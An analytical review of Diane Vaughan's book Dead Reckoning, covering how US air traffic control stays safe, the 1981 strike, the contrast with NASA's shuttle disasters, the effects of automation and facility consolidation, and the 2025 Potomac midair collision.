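# Diane Vaughan's Dead Reckoning: air traffic control, automation and system risk

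## What did Vaughan study, and how?

*Dead Reckoning* (2021) is a book about air traffic control in the United States by Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Columbia University. Vaughan set out to explain why the system is so safe and how successive changes in technology and organization affected it. The title is a navigation term for working out a ship's position, with no landmark in view, from its last known position, its speed, its heading and the time elapsed. Controllers deduce where aircraft are and where they will be in much the same way, and Vaughan extends the term to organizations trying to judge where they stand and what lies ahead.

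Vaughan had written three books on how things go wrong in organizations, the last on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In all three, she told Columbia News in *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), people missed, misread or ignored early warning signs until some harm followed. For her next project she wanted a "negative case", one where the outcome she had learned to expect does not appear. She told Larry Au, in *Q&A with Diane Vaughan, Author of Dead Reckoning* (2022), that air traffic control was the only risky technical workplace she could think of where the job was standard enough for her to sit beside people and follow it. She expected the project to produce an article or two, and began by asking what makes the system so safe ("or is it?") and what controllers do that technology cannot replace.

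### One flight through the system

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a government agency, runs US air traffic control. In the FAA's podcast episode *How Air Traffic Works*, Jennifer Ross, a manager at the agency, traces a flight from Washington to San Francisco. A controller in the airport tower clears the aircraft for takeoff and handles it for about the first five miles. The tower then passes it to a TRACON (terminal radar approach control facility), a radar room whose controllers cover the airspace out to 20 to 40 miles from the airport and up to between 15,000 and 23,000 feet. Above and beyond that, the flight is handled by one of 21 air route traffic control centers, or "centers". One center passes the aircraft to the next across the country until it starts its descent a little past Colorado. It then passes to the Northern California TRACON and finally to the San Francisco tower.

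Each of these transfers is a handoff. Centers and TRACONs divide their airspace into sectors, and NASA's *How Air Traffic Control Works* explains that one or two controllers staff each sector. As an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, its flight number flashes on the next controller's radar display. Once the handoff is complete, the receiving controller is responsible for keeping that aircraft clear of other aircraft, and the crew switches to the new sector's radio frequency. A crew flying between San Francisco and Washington may talk to more than twenty controllers.

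Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, called separation. In center airspace, where aircraft fly fast, this is five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. TRACON controllers can usually bring aircraft as close as three nautical miles to each other, and near the airport, controllers can rely on sight.

A spacing problem at one airport can spread to other facilities. If a crosswind makes the San Francisco tower ask for five more miles between arrivals, Ross says, the TRACON has to pass the request back to the center, where it may grow to 20 miles between aircraft. The FAA's Command Center, which was in Herndon, Virginia, at the time of Vaughan's first fieldwork, according to the 9/11 Commission, watches for these problems across the country. Its staff plan two or three days ahead, agree new routes with airlines and facilities when thunderstorms close the usual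 ones, and hold flights on the ground when their destination cannot take them. Bad weather over Kansas City can therefore keep a San Francisco flight at its gate in Washington, even when it is sunny in both Washington and San Francisco.

### Normal accidents, high reliability and system effects

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, argued that some technologies will produce accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that they have so little slack that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can stop it. Air traffic has a good deal of both, which is reason for concern if Perrow is right. Controllers can delay an aircraft by slowing it or sending it round a racetrack-shaped holding pattern,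 but they cannot stop it in midair.

In the 1980s, a school of research on high-reliability organizations grew up around a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Its researchers started from the opposite observation, that some organizations run dangerous technologies for years with very few accidents. The Berkeley group counted aircraft carriers and air traffic control among them. The researchers looked for the explanation inside the organization, in its training, its backups and its habit of treating small failures as serious.

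Vaughan asks a similar question but argues that earlier research left too much out. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), an article comparing air traffic control with NASA, she credits Perrow with identifying what makes technical systems prone to error, then names two gaps in research on accidents and safety. First, few scholars had followed a problem through every level at once, from national politics through the organization to the person at the console. Second, nobody had properly explained why, when two complex organizations do similar work under similar constraints, one has catastrophes and the other does not. She adds that competition for money, staff and equipment connects the political, organizational and individual levels, and that researchers do not always acknowledge this.

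The complaint about Perrow is that his theory, which is based on the properties of technology, leaves out too much about the budgets and institutions around that technology and cannot easily explain how a complex, tightly coupled system keeps working. This is a little unfair to Perrow, who writes at length about commercial pressure on captains in his chapter on shipping. High-reliability research is criticized because describing a well-run organization does not explain how it became well run, or what happens to it when Congress cuts its funding.

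In what Vaughan calls *system effects*, conditions and actors outside an organization change it, those changes alter the workplace and the tasks, and the people who do the tasks interpret the changes and respond. In her book's first example, airlines draw up schedules to suit their own business, and those schedules make controllers' work busier at some times and quieter at others.

Other examples run over decades. Understanding Society's *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023), a review of the book, cites federal budget limits that delayed long-range radar, the spread of commercial jets, and the military's demand for staff during the Vietnam War. The last two had large effects on air traffic control, though nobody involved in them was trying to redesign it.

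### From flags to radar, and the strike of 1981

If outside events affect an organization this slowly, a study of its present needs a history. Vaughan gives history a limited causal role. In a passage that Understanding Society quotes, she writes that the past influences the present only through the many people and organizations whose actions affect a developing system, often in ways they did not foresee.

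In 1929 the airport operator at St. Louis employed Archie League, usually regarded as the first air traffic controller, to prevent collisions. According to the FAA's *Air Traffic Control*, League had a red flag for "hold", a checkered flag for "go", a folding chair and a wheelbarrow. Vaughan explains that the wheelbarrow was for moving everything to the other end of the runway when the wind changed.

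In December 1935 a group of airlines opened a station at Newark, New Jersey, to control traffic between airports. Controllers there followed flights on maps and blackboards, and pushed pointed markers, nicknamed "shrimp boats", across the map. They had no radio link with the aircraft, so they telephoned instructions to airline dispatchers and radio operators, who relayed them to pilots. The federal government took over Newark and two similar stations in July 1936, and these were the forerunners of today's centers. In the 1940s racks of paper strips replaced the blackboards. Radar followed after the Second World War, but in 1955 controllers at the Washington center were still sliding plastic shrimp boats across a horizontal radar screen. By August 1975 computers displayed each aircraft's identity and altitude directly on the screens at every center, and 61 of the busiest airports had similar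 equipment.

The FAA presents this as a success that put the country at the leading edge of technology. Vaughan instead emphasizes that the system on the ground kept falling behind, reacting to changes that others had started. Airlines and the military had strong reasons to pay for faster and larger aircraft, while the ground system depended on government money. By the late 1970s, in her account, controllers were short-staffed and working overtime on old and faulty equipment.

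In August 1981 members of the controllers' union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), went on strike, which was illegal for federal employees. President Ronald Reagan ordered them back and fired those who refused. Vaughan's 2024 article puts the number fired at over 14,000, which looks like an error. The ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* gives 11,345, and the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration* gives "over 11,000". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, examined the system that August and September, and its *Air Traffic Control System* reports about 11,400 strikers in a workforce of 17,272. Those figures mean the government fired roughly two-thirds of its controllers, rather than the four-fifths that Vaughan's number implies.

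Either way, the system lost a great many experienced controllers. The NTSB surveyed 45 facilities, interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors, and concluded that the FAA had not compromised its basic procedures to keep the system running. This suggests that keeping aircraft apart does not depend on experienced staff alone. The system coped partly by taking on less work. Its capacity for scheduled airline traffic fell to between 75 and 83 percent of the level before the strike, and the FAA did not lift the last of its special restrictions until the spring of 1984. The controllers hired after the strike formed a new union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA).

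Modernization went badly too. The FAA announced a comprehensive plan in 1982 and replaced it in 1991 with one that called for more automation. It then had trouble building the more ambitious systems and settled for step-by-step improvements. When Vaughan arrived in 2000, her headset and the computers and keyboards around her were 1960s models. At the smallest facility she studied, controllers switched their microphones on and off with foot pedals they had taped together.

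### Four facilities over seventeen years

Vaughan first got in through a public tour of Boston Center, the high-altitude radar facility in New Hampshire, which she signed up for in 1998 and which nobody else attended. She went on to study that center, the Boston TRACON, the tower at Boston's Logan airport, and the small but busy tower at Bedford, Massachusetts. She chose these four because together they covered the kinds of work controllers do, and because they passed aircraft to one another, which let her watch a handoff from both ends.

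Vaughan did her main fieldwork from March 2000 to June 2001. She plugged in a headset beside controllers as they worked live traffic, returning at different hours and on different days because the traffic varied. She also interviewed them because, as she told Au, nobody can see what another person is thinking. One of her most productive questions was about a mistake they remembered and what they had learned from it. Years later, many could still describe who had been in the room, which aircraft were in the sky and how their heart had reacted.

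Three months after she left the field to write, hijackers flew two aircraft out of Boston into the World Trade Center. Three of her four facilities had handled those flights. Controllers across the country then cleared the sky in little more than two hours, and Vaughan thought the system's past had shaped how they did it. She went back in 2002, and the planned articles became what she calls a historical ethnography, which combines close observation of a workplace with research on how it came to be as it is. She returned again in the fall of 2017, after the FAA had automated much of the work and moved the TRACON into a new building.

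Besides observing and interviewing, Vaughan surveyed a larger number of people who worked in the air traffic control system. She drew on archives for the history, and controllers came up to her to describe incidents from their own careers.

Vaughan's fieldwork gave her material that few studies of safety have. Research on accidents usually begins after the accident, as her own work on Challenger did, so researchers have to guard against hindsight. For Dead Reckoning, she watched controllers deal with problems before anyone knew how they would turn out. Because she went back, she could also compare the same organizations before and after a shock without relying only on what people remembered.

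All four facilities are in one region, though, which limits how far the findings apply. Vaughan treats them as a microcosm of the national system, but she also insists that no two facilities are alike, because each has its own airspace and practices. One controller told her, "You move to a different place, you have to become a different person." If that is right, controllers in Atlanta or Los Angeles may not use the methods she saw around Boston. Her more general claim, that controllers everywhere must adapt standard rules to local conditions, is more likely to hold outside the region.

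Vaughan's interviewees were also volunteers who had stayed in the job. When she asked whether the work was stressful, one answered that those who found it stressful and risky had left long ago. The answer reveals something about the culture, but also shows that her sample was biased. New England's new automated system began operating in 2004, and Vaughan was not in the control rooms between 2002 and 2017, so she had to depend on records and recollection for the early years of automation.

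Vaughan never observed an accident. She heard many stories about close calls and could document how controllers notice and correct errors, but she could not measure how much their skill affects the accident rate compared with better aircraft, cockpit equipment or spare capacity in the sky. The comparison with NASA is of limited help because air traffic control and NASA differ in so much besides their safety records. NASA was launching an experimental vehicle a few times a year, while controllers handle standardized aircraft all day, every day, and have had far more chances to learn from small mistakes.

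## Why does she think air traffic control is so safe?

Vaughan's central finding, according to Understanding Society, is that the system's safety depends above all on what controllers have learned through training and experience. They notice and correct problems while they are still small. She explains how they do this by looking at their training and at how they anticipate one another, argue and use rules.

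Much of a controller's skill is prediction, because aircraft move too fast for controllers to simply react to what is on the screen. Few real conflicts are head-on, but that case shows how little time there can be. Two jets flying straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots (nautical miles an hour), close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. At that rate they cover the five-mile separation minimum in about 19 seconds. If the controller spends ten of those seconds giving an instruction and hearing the pilot repeat it, the jets cover more than half that distance before either begins to turn. To have two minutes before the jets reach the minimum, the controller has to spot the conflict when they are 37 miles apart, and one of them may still be in another controller's sector.

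### Training until the routine is automatic

New controllers start at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City, which some of them compared to a military boot camp. Au cites a passage about men phoning their wives in tears after training. They then move to a facility, where they work live traffic as apprentices with a trainer beside them. The trainer teaches them things that are hard to put in a manual. In an example Vaughan gave Columbia News, the trainer points out how a man has just answered and predicts that he won't be able to do what the apprentice asked.

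With enough repetition, controllers carry out the basics "without thinking". Vaughan told Au that they are still thinking, but routine work no longer takes up their attention, so they can focus on anything unusual. She calls this expertise "embodied" because it changes how controllers see and hear as well as what they know. They learn to scan the whole sequence of traffic without fixing on one aircraft, and to follow what everyone else in the room is saying while handling their own traffic. Understanding Society compares this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's account of how a novice radiologist learns to read an X-ray, a skill that experts have but cannot fully explain.

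Controllers also learn to keep fear at a distance. They described the job to Vaughan as "99% boredom, 1% sheer terror", and said that the stress came from their colleagues, not the airplanes. One controller at Boston Tower looked down at the planes and pretended they were a childhood train set. Some said that in an emergency they were too busy following the rules to feel anything until afterwards. At around 40, controllers also start leaving more room between aircraft because they feel themselves slowing down.

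Vaughan says that the training transforms people. It probably does, but it also selects them. According to her publisher, the title of the book's section on the academy includes "Survival of the Fittest", and people who already had quick hearing and steady nerves would be more likely to get through. Interviews with those who did cannot separate the two effects. It is also unclear whether the training had to be so harsh. When Au asked her that directly, Vaughan described what the training achieved and added that the FAA later softened it, and that this affected dead reckoning. Long practice on live traffic might have produced the same skill without the harshness.

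### Anticipating and arguing with one another

Controllers have to predict their colleagues as well as the aircraft, because every flight soon becomes another controller's responsibility. Some of those colleagues are in other buildings, out of sight. Controllers can predict them because of what Vaughan calls ethnocognition, which combines knowledge that all controllers share, from common training and rules, with detailed knowledge of the local airspace.

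Vaughan draws the idea mainly from Clifford Geertz and Edwin Hutchins. Geertz, an anthropologist, held that people interpret events through the culture of a particular place. Hutchins, who studied airline cockpits, argued that a crew's thinking is spread across the pilots and their instruments, so that no single person holds all of it. Vaughan extends this to people working in different facilities. For example, a center controller who sees a storm moving over an arrival route might expect the TRACON to ask for wider spacing and begin slowing aircraft before the request comes, without either controller having to explain why.

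When anticipation fails, controllers have to negotiate, which Vaughan calls boundary work. To move an aircraft across a line in the sky, a controller must pass it to another controller on the ground, who can refuse by saying "unable".

Suppose a TRACON has more arrivals than it can line up for the runway. Its controller refuses the next handoff, and the center controller has to put that aircraft in a holding pattern. This crowds the center's sector and soon backs up the sector behind it. The refusal is a nuisance to everybody, but several controllers now know about the TRACON's problem and have reason to want it solved. They also have to argue it out right away, because the aircraft keep moving. Vaughan found that these disputes were a major source of stress, with controllers shouting at one another within and between facilities.

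She links the shouting to how the organization works. Air traffic control is formally a hierarchy, but she says that in practice it is a heterarchy. She takes the term from the sociologist David Stark, who studied with Daniel Beunza how Wall Street traders with different points of view learned from their disagreements. Controllers sit side by side in teams of three to eight with a supervisor, all doing the same kind of work. They argue with each other, with neighboring facilities and with FAA managers, and their union, NATCA, backs them when they do.

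### Improvising from the rules

Controllers also rely on rules, and they told Vaughan that the work was not risky if you followed all of them. But the rules are national and airspace varies from place to place, so whenever a new procedure or piece of equipment arrives, controllers ask, "How can we make this work here?" Some of their informal solutions worked so well that the FAA made them official. At a controllers' conference in 2022, Vaughan said that all this structure and routine allows controllers to be flexible in an orderly way.

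Suppose, for example, that the radar fails at a facility that keeps a paper strip for each flight. Controllers would at first work from the strips and their memory of where the aircraft were. If that were not enough, they could hold the aircraft in a stack, each at a different altitude, and close the airspace to new arrivals.

These measures could fairly be called layered safeguards, though Vaughan doesn't use that term. Each makes up for a weakness in the one before. Controllers can draw on memory immediately, but it soon goes out of date because a jet at 480 knots travels eight nautical miles a minute. The strips last longer, but they show a flight's plan rather than its current position. Stacking is slow and wasteful, but it works without radar because pilots can report their altitudes by radio. Closing the airspace depends on neighboring controllers agreeing to hold traffic in their own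 sectors, which is another example of boundary work.

In such a failure, the controllers' skill would matter most at the start, when they only had time to work from their mental picture of the traffic. Much of the remaining protection would already come from the flight strips and the rule that 1,000 feet of vertical separation is enough.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 tested the whole system. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021) recounts that both aircraft from Boston had hit the World Trade Center by 9:03 a.m., and that the FAA responded with the first national ground stop in US history, an order that kept aircraft from taking off. The trade publication AIN (2007) reports that the FAA's administrator, Jane Garvey, gave that order at 9:26, following New York's lead and a verbal order from the transportation secretary. After news came at 9:42 that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, Ben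 Sliney, the national operations manager at the Command Center, gave an unprecedented order for every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

Some 4,000 aircraft landed in a little over two hours, without incident. That rounded figure comes from Vaughan's publisher, which says more than 650 facilities took part, while a library catalogue's abstract of the book says more than 550. Au puts the number of aircraft at 4,395 and the 9/11 Commission at about 4,500. AIN lists an early estimate of 4,300, the 4,873 that Garvey gave in testimony to Congress, and a later FAA figure of 4,546. Differences in what people counted cannot fully explain the spread, because Garvey's figure is the highest even though she left out aircraft flying by visual rules.

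Controllers were handling aircraft they had never worked before and sending them to airports where nobody expected them. One told Vaughan that structure and routine got them through: "if we have to improvise, we improvise from the base". The order was new, but to carry it out controllers mostly did what they did every day: they turned aircraft, handed them off, put them in sequence and landed them. They had to invent the combination, and they had long practice at fitting standard procedures to odd circumstances.

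Conditions on September 11 made the controllers' task easier in some ways. The weather was what pilots call "severe clear", Dwyre notes, and because of the ground stop hardly any new flights were joining the aircraft already up. Many of those aircraft would have landed within two hours anyway, though at other airports. Hierarchy also helped, since those at the top set the goal and left facilities to work out how to meet it. The day is good evidence that controllers can improvise on a huge scale when the goal is simple and traffic is falling, but weaker evidence about a crisis in which traffic keeps arriving.

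### The comparison with NASA

Improvising around the rules can also kill people, as Vaughan knew from her work on Challenger. All four of the facilities she studied were safe, so she uses NASA as the unsafe case for comparison. *Organizational rituals of risk and error* (Vaughan, 2009) compared the two agencies' daily encounters with risk well before the book came out, and her 2024 article develops the comparison.

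Both agencies are government monopolies that move people by air on a schedule, and both were chronically short of money. NASA won approval for the space shuttle by promising Congress that it would almost pay for itself by carrying customers' cargo, but the shuttle never reached the promised launch rate. Delays were therefore expensive, and engineers had to show that a component clearly threatened safety before anyone would stop a flight.

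One such component was the O-ring, a rubber seal that kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Engineers expected no damage to the seals, but they found some in 1981 and judged it acceptable. Over the following years they accepted more and more damage. Each time, their tests indicated that if the first seal failed, a second would hold. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Through a series of decisions that look reasonable, people come to accept a departure from what the design predicted as normal.

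On the evening before the Challenger launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. They presented their case in a teleconference of 34 people at three sites. They had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of the data contradicted their proposed limit. NASA managers attacked the analysis. Thiokol left the call to confer, and four of its managers reversed the recommendation without including the engineers. When NASA asked for further comments, nobody spoke. Thiokol's engineers did not know that people at the other two sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch. According to Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, it was 36°F at liftoff. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

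Vaughan contrasts those silent engineers with the shouting controllers. The engineers were subordinates who had lost the argument and followed the rules of a hierarchy. A controller who says "unable" has something close to a veto, because whoever is sending the aircraft then has to hold it. Vaughan suggests, with a "perhaps", that a more open, heterarchical discussion might have led to a different decision on Challenger.

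The caution is justified, because NASA was less simply hierarchical than the contrast implies. By Vaughan's own account, it put engineers from different specialties in the same work group so that they would disagree, and it sent each launch through a four-level review at which outsiders attacked the analysis. The reviews even did some harm, because engineers fixed each problem a review found before going on to the next level, which made the case for flying look stronger every time.

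The agencies also differ in ways that could explain their safety records regardless of who was allowed to argue. Because the shuttle was experimental, every mission produced anomalies, so one more did not stand out, and at first engineers had no rules for judging them. Controllers have a clear numerical standard, which is that two aircraft must be at least five miles apart.

Controllers also get feedback faster than NASA's engineers did. As Hond explains, the engineers could not get readings from the O-rings during a flight and had to wait for the shuttle to return. Challenger was the 25th shuttle launch, so they had 24 earlier flights to learn from. Controllers discover anomalies while the aircraft are moving, and usually see within minutes whether a correction has worked. This may be why their improvising has not become dangerous as NASA's did. Vaughan's article gives no test for telling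 a healthy local repair from the start of normalized deviance, but quick, clear feedback seems the most likely candidate.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is better evidence for her view. Launch pad cameras recorded a large piece of foam hitting the wing. Foam had struck the shuttle many times before, and in an essay on the two accidents Vaughan describes the same gradual slide that led to the Challenger accident. But this time engineers had a warning while the crew was still in orbit, and they asked several times for satellite photographs of the damage. The mission manager turned them down, in some cases because they had not gone through the proper channels. Slow feedback cannot explain those refusals. Photographs might not have saved the crew, but the hierarchy kept the engineers from finding out how bad the damage was.

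The evidence that open argument keeps air traffic control safe is weaker. After the government broke the controllers' union, PATCO, in 1981, controllers had no union for several years. The system kept running, with less traffic at first, without the kind of collapse that Vaughan's comparison might suggest. A union may make it easier for controllers to object, but the system can evidently stay safe for some time without one.

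### Has she found the cause?

Reviewers admired the book but differed on what it achieved. The review in *Social Forces* says that it "shows exactly how" people in organizations achieve excellence. The *American Journal of Sociology* is more guarded. In a passage quoted on a bookseller's page, its reviewer notes that US commercial passenger service had had exactly two fatalities since 2010, and credits Vaughan with "valuable texture and tantalizing clues". (That count predates the midair collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people.) On the question of why air traffic control is so safe, the second assessment seems fairer, since clues fall short of an explanation.

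In *Keeping Us Safe in the Sky*, Hallett (2023) calls the book the kind of publication that comes along once every 25 years or so. He has a reservation about a boundary Vaughan draws, which he attributes to her background in the Challenger research and not to any agenda.

Several protections improved together. After an airliner and a light aircraft collided near Los Angeles in 1986, for instance, Congress required airliners to carry equipment that detects nearby aircraft and warns the crew without relying on anyone on the ground. Vaughan's fieldwork could not separate the effect of that equipment from the effect of controllers' skill. That would require comparing facilities where training, staffing or the freedom to argue differed but the aircraft and their equipment were the same.

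Vaughan's 2024 article comes closest to a reply, although she does not address her reviewers in it. She argues that people's choices are "not simply an output of structure" and that they feed back into the system as a whole. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how much of the safety comes from controllers and how much from equipment, because controllers make the equipment work in each place. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants a single cause, but it is less help to an agency deciding whether to spend additional money on controllers or computers.

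## What did automation and reorganization do to risk?

When Vaughan returned in 2017, she found new automated equipment and a new building. The FAA had made these changes while it was short of controllers. In her 2024 article, Vaughan argues that modernization and the staffing shortage began separately in the 1990s, then combined in the 2000s and made the system riskier.

### New equipment and too few people

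NextGen, the FAA's modernization program, was meant to shift navigation from ground equipment to satellites, which meant putting new automated equipment in control rooms. Air & Space Magazine's *Air Traffic Control Enters the 21st Century* traces the program to the summer of 2000, when traffic overwhelmed the system for the second year running and Congress told the FAA to modernize. In 2007, the agency published its plan for how NextGen would operate. Vaughan describes NextGen as running in New England by 2004, so she seems to use the name for the whole modernization effort, which she dates from the early 1990s.

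As part of that effort, the FAA merged facilities. Many TRACONs occupied deteriorating buildings from the 1960s, and the FAA could avoid the cost of upgrading them by moving several into one large regional building.

Meanwhile, budget cuts were shrinking the workforce. Vaughan told Au that hiring was shut down from 1992 through 2004, just as controllers hired in the 1980s were approaching retirement. The 1981 strike made this worse because the agency had replaced most of its controllers at once and could expect many of the replacements to leave at about the same time. Controllers must retire at 56, so someone hired at 25 in 1982 had to retire by 2013. That year, according to the book, the FAA had to cut $637 million from its budget and ordered almost all its staff to take an unpaid day off in each pay period.

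Modernization and hiring both took up experienced controllers' time. Every hour spent training an apprentice kept an experienced controller from other work. Those controllers also had to learn the new equipment. In merged facilities, they had to learn their neighbors' airspace and teach their own to those neighbors.

### The Boston consolidation

The FAA had already merged TRACONs elsewhere without much trouble. Those facilities had similar airspace and traffic, so their controllers could learn to work one another's sectors. Boston was an experiment because the FAA planned to combine its TRACON with two smaller, simpler ones and still train every controller to work every sector. Controllers from Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into the new building in January 2004. Those from the Cape TRACON were to follow in 2018.

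The new building was spacious and comfortable, but this was a problem in the control room. One controller said the move was like going "from a shoe box to an airplane hangar". Controllers were used to working in the dark, with six to eight people close enough to hear and see each other. The new room was a large, bright oval with a high ceiling.

The controllers' workstations ran around the outer wall. The new equipment made these wider and deeper, so controllers no longer sat elbow to elbow, and they had trouble hearing one another. A ring of connected desks for managers, supervisors, traffic planners and weather staff stood in the middle. Supervisors couldn't hear their controllers, and they couldn't reach them quickly because the ring had only three openings.

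This mattered because controllers rely on overhearing one another. A controller who can't hear a colleague refuse an aircraft finds out later that traffic is backing up, and has less time to slow her own planes. Vaughan told Columbia News that the new facility "interfered with dead reckoning", and the difficulty of overhearing colleagues is probably much of what she meant.

Pay also caused trouble, because the FAA sets controllers' salaries partly by how complex their facility's traffic is. The Manchester controllers were paid Boston salaries when they moved in, before they could work Boston's harder airspace. Training was supposed to close this gap, but the staffing shortage hindered it. Boston's controllers mastered the Manchester airspace easily, but the first two Manchester controllers to train on Boston's airspace failed early on, which Vaughan says devastated everyone. Some senior controllers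 retired early, when the facility could hardly spare them.

### How the controllers repaired it

The Boston TRACON was officially responsible for making the merger work. Its controllers also felt morally obliged to recreate the culture of their old workplace, where people looked out for one another. Managers, union representatives and controllers from both facilities formed a Cooperative Work Group, but Vaughan reports that its members did not work together very well at first.

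The group first redesigned the room, working with FAA architects and technical staff to replace the central ring of desks with two smaller rings, each with four exits. In her article, Vaughan mentions no change to the lighting or the wide workstations, so controllers may have had to get used to them.

Next the group divided the airspace into "Boston North" and "Boston South". Controllers from both facilities shared some sectors, while each facility kept others for itself. Pay now depended on the difficulty of the airspace a controller had learned to work. Manchester controllers could stay with the traffic they knew or train for harder sectors and earn more.

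Building a common culture took longer. Senior controllers taught and corrected newcomers every day, during live traffic and away from it. The group also wrote a code, "The Five Core Values of PULSE: A Unifying Code of Moral Conduct", which everyone approved. Boston then became the prototype for other planned mergers of large and small TRACONs.

The repair seems to have undone part of the original plan. If Manchester controllers could stay in their own sectors, managers could no longer count on assigning any controller to any position, and that flexibility was presumably one of the merger's attractions. Vaughan shows that controllers fixed problems that had made their work harder, but she gives no figures for errors before or after, so it is hard to tell how much safer the repair made the facility.

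Vaughan thinks controllers could do this because they had a formal say in such changes. Previously, they had adapted the FAA's standard changes only informally. After several public failures with new technology, the Clinton administration gave them a legal right to take part in designing, developing and introducing new technology and new ways of organizing the work. Vaughan dates this to "the 1990s" in one place and to 1991 in another. Clinton did not take office until January 1993, but she names him both times, so the year is more likely to be wrong than the attribution to him.

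Even if controllers gained this right in the 1990s, they still got a badly designed control room in 2004. Vaughan does not explain how much they took part in its design. Perhaps nobody consulted them properly, or they approved a plan whose faults showed only once people were working traffic there. In the second case, controllers need time and money to change the room after they move in, as well as a say in its design.

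### What automation did to skill

Vaughan offers less evidence about the automated tools themselves. In one episode, the wind shifted in a way the technology was not designed to predict. Controllers turned the technology off that day and guided aircraft to the airport manually.

Vaughan worries more about newer controllers. Traditionally, a controller lines up arriving aircraft by telling each pilot where to turn and when to descend. On the automated routes, aircraft follow a standard path and controllers intervene much less. Vaughan told Au that aircraft sometimes came off these routes, and that neither the pilots nor the new controllers could handle it. She called this "a continuing risk".

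The two examples suggest that the danger from a new technology may come some years after it is introduced. At first, its failures do little harm because the people using it still remember how to work without it, but the risk grows as those people retire.

Vaughan's fieldwork cannot show how much of this is due to automation, though, because training was shortened at about the same time. When the FAA started hiring again, it sped up training to catch up, and Vaughan says the new controllers lacked the expertise older controllers had built up through experience. They would probably have struggled with an unusual situation even if the routes had not been automated.

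"Loss of skill" can also mean either that experienced controllers get rusty or that new ones never learn. The publisher of Vaughan (2021) quotes a reviewer who writes of automation "with consequent loss of skills and many controllers' jobs". That suggests the first meaning, but Vaughan described the second to Au. Regular practice without the tools might be enough for experienced controllers, while new ones would need a longer apprenticeship. The reviewer also links lost jobs to automation, but Vaughan blames the shortage of controllers on budget cuts and retirements.

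All of this evidence is observation and testimony. Vaughan does not report how often controllers let aircraft get too close before and after automation, or whether newer controllers did so more often than experienced ones. Experienced workers in many trades think newcomers are badly trained, and they are sometimes wrong. A proper test would compare controllers trained under the old and new systems on the same traffic, with the automated routes unavailable.

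### Seven effects to expect

Vaughan ends her article with seven things that she expects system effects to produce in any complex organization:

- People find it hard to predict how a change will affect an organization's structure, culture, thinking and everyday work.
- New technology and new forms of organization bring unplanned costs and risks, her "liabilities of innovation".
- Modernizing causes problems because the organization has to patch new parts onto old ones.
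- Neither insiders nor outsiders can identify the systemic causes of a failure, so they cannot prevent it from happening again.
- Standard rules and equipment conflict with the need to adapt to local conditions.
- Automation wears away skills that people gained through experience.
- Workers may start changes and repairs that keep the system going.

The Boston merger illustrates most of these. The fourth comes from NASA, which lost a second shuttle 17 years after the first, and the sixth rests mainly on what Vaughan heard and saw of automated routes. The first three are fairly safe predictions, since almost any large project brings surprises and unplanned costs. The list also doesn't show how often each effect occurs or how much harm it does. It is more useful as a set of questions to ask before a change than as a theory that a single case could refute.

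### The collision over the Potomac

The midair collision near Washington in January 2025 is a useful check on Vaughan's account because it happened after she published the book, and other people investigated the collision. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains how an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport.

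The jet was approaching the airport's longest runway when the tower controller asked its crew to circle to a shorter one, to leave room for departures. The path to the shorter runway crossed a helicopter route. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. They said they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which meant they would keep clear of it themselves. The controller agreed.

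The helicopter crew were probably looking at a different aircraft. Because of poor radio reception, they had not heard the word "circling". When the controller later told them to pass behind the jet, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch and blocked the instruction.

Several of the NTSB's findings fit Vaughan's account well. After a near-collision in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts. The FAA refused, partly because it said the term was for hazards on the ground.

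In 2023 the TRACON that feeds the airport asked for a lower arrival rate. The NTSB's chair told Congress that the TRACON's manager said the request never reached higher levels because it was "too political" (Homendy 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

The FAA also had data that pointed to the danger. Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated system flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period. This resembles the fourth effect on Vaughan's list, except that the controllers had identified one of the causes and could not get anyone to act on it.

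Outside pressure on the tower had grown for decades, as Vaughan would expect. The tower handled about 175,000 airline flights in 1991 and 294,000 in 2024. Airlines often created surges by scheduling the flights they were allowed in a two-hour period within its middle hour. In 2018 the FAA downgraded the tower to a lower pay level, and experienced controllers left for better-paying facilities. The NTSB could not directly connect the downgrade to the collision.

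The controllers' group in Washington had much less power than the one in Boston. Boston's group included managers and had the help of FAA architects, so it could get the room rebuilt and the pay rules changed. Washington's group was informal and depended on officials elsewhere who did not have to answer it. Controllers there had local knowledge and a union, two of the things Vaughan credits for the system's resilience, but the route stayed where it was.

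Some of what controllers did at Reagan National is hard to fit into Vaughan's account. She admires controllers for asking "How can we make this work here?" The tower's operations manager testified that controllers there would "just make it work" and that this had become normal. They relied on visual separation and sent arrivals to the shorter runway to keep traffic moving. The NTSB concluded that relying on visual separation had led to a drift in practice that made a collision more likely, and it cited Vaughan's own work on Challenger to explain that drift.

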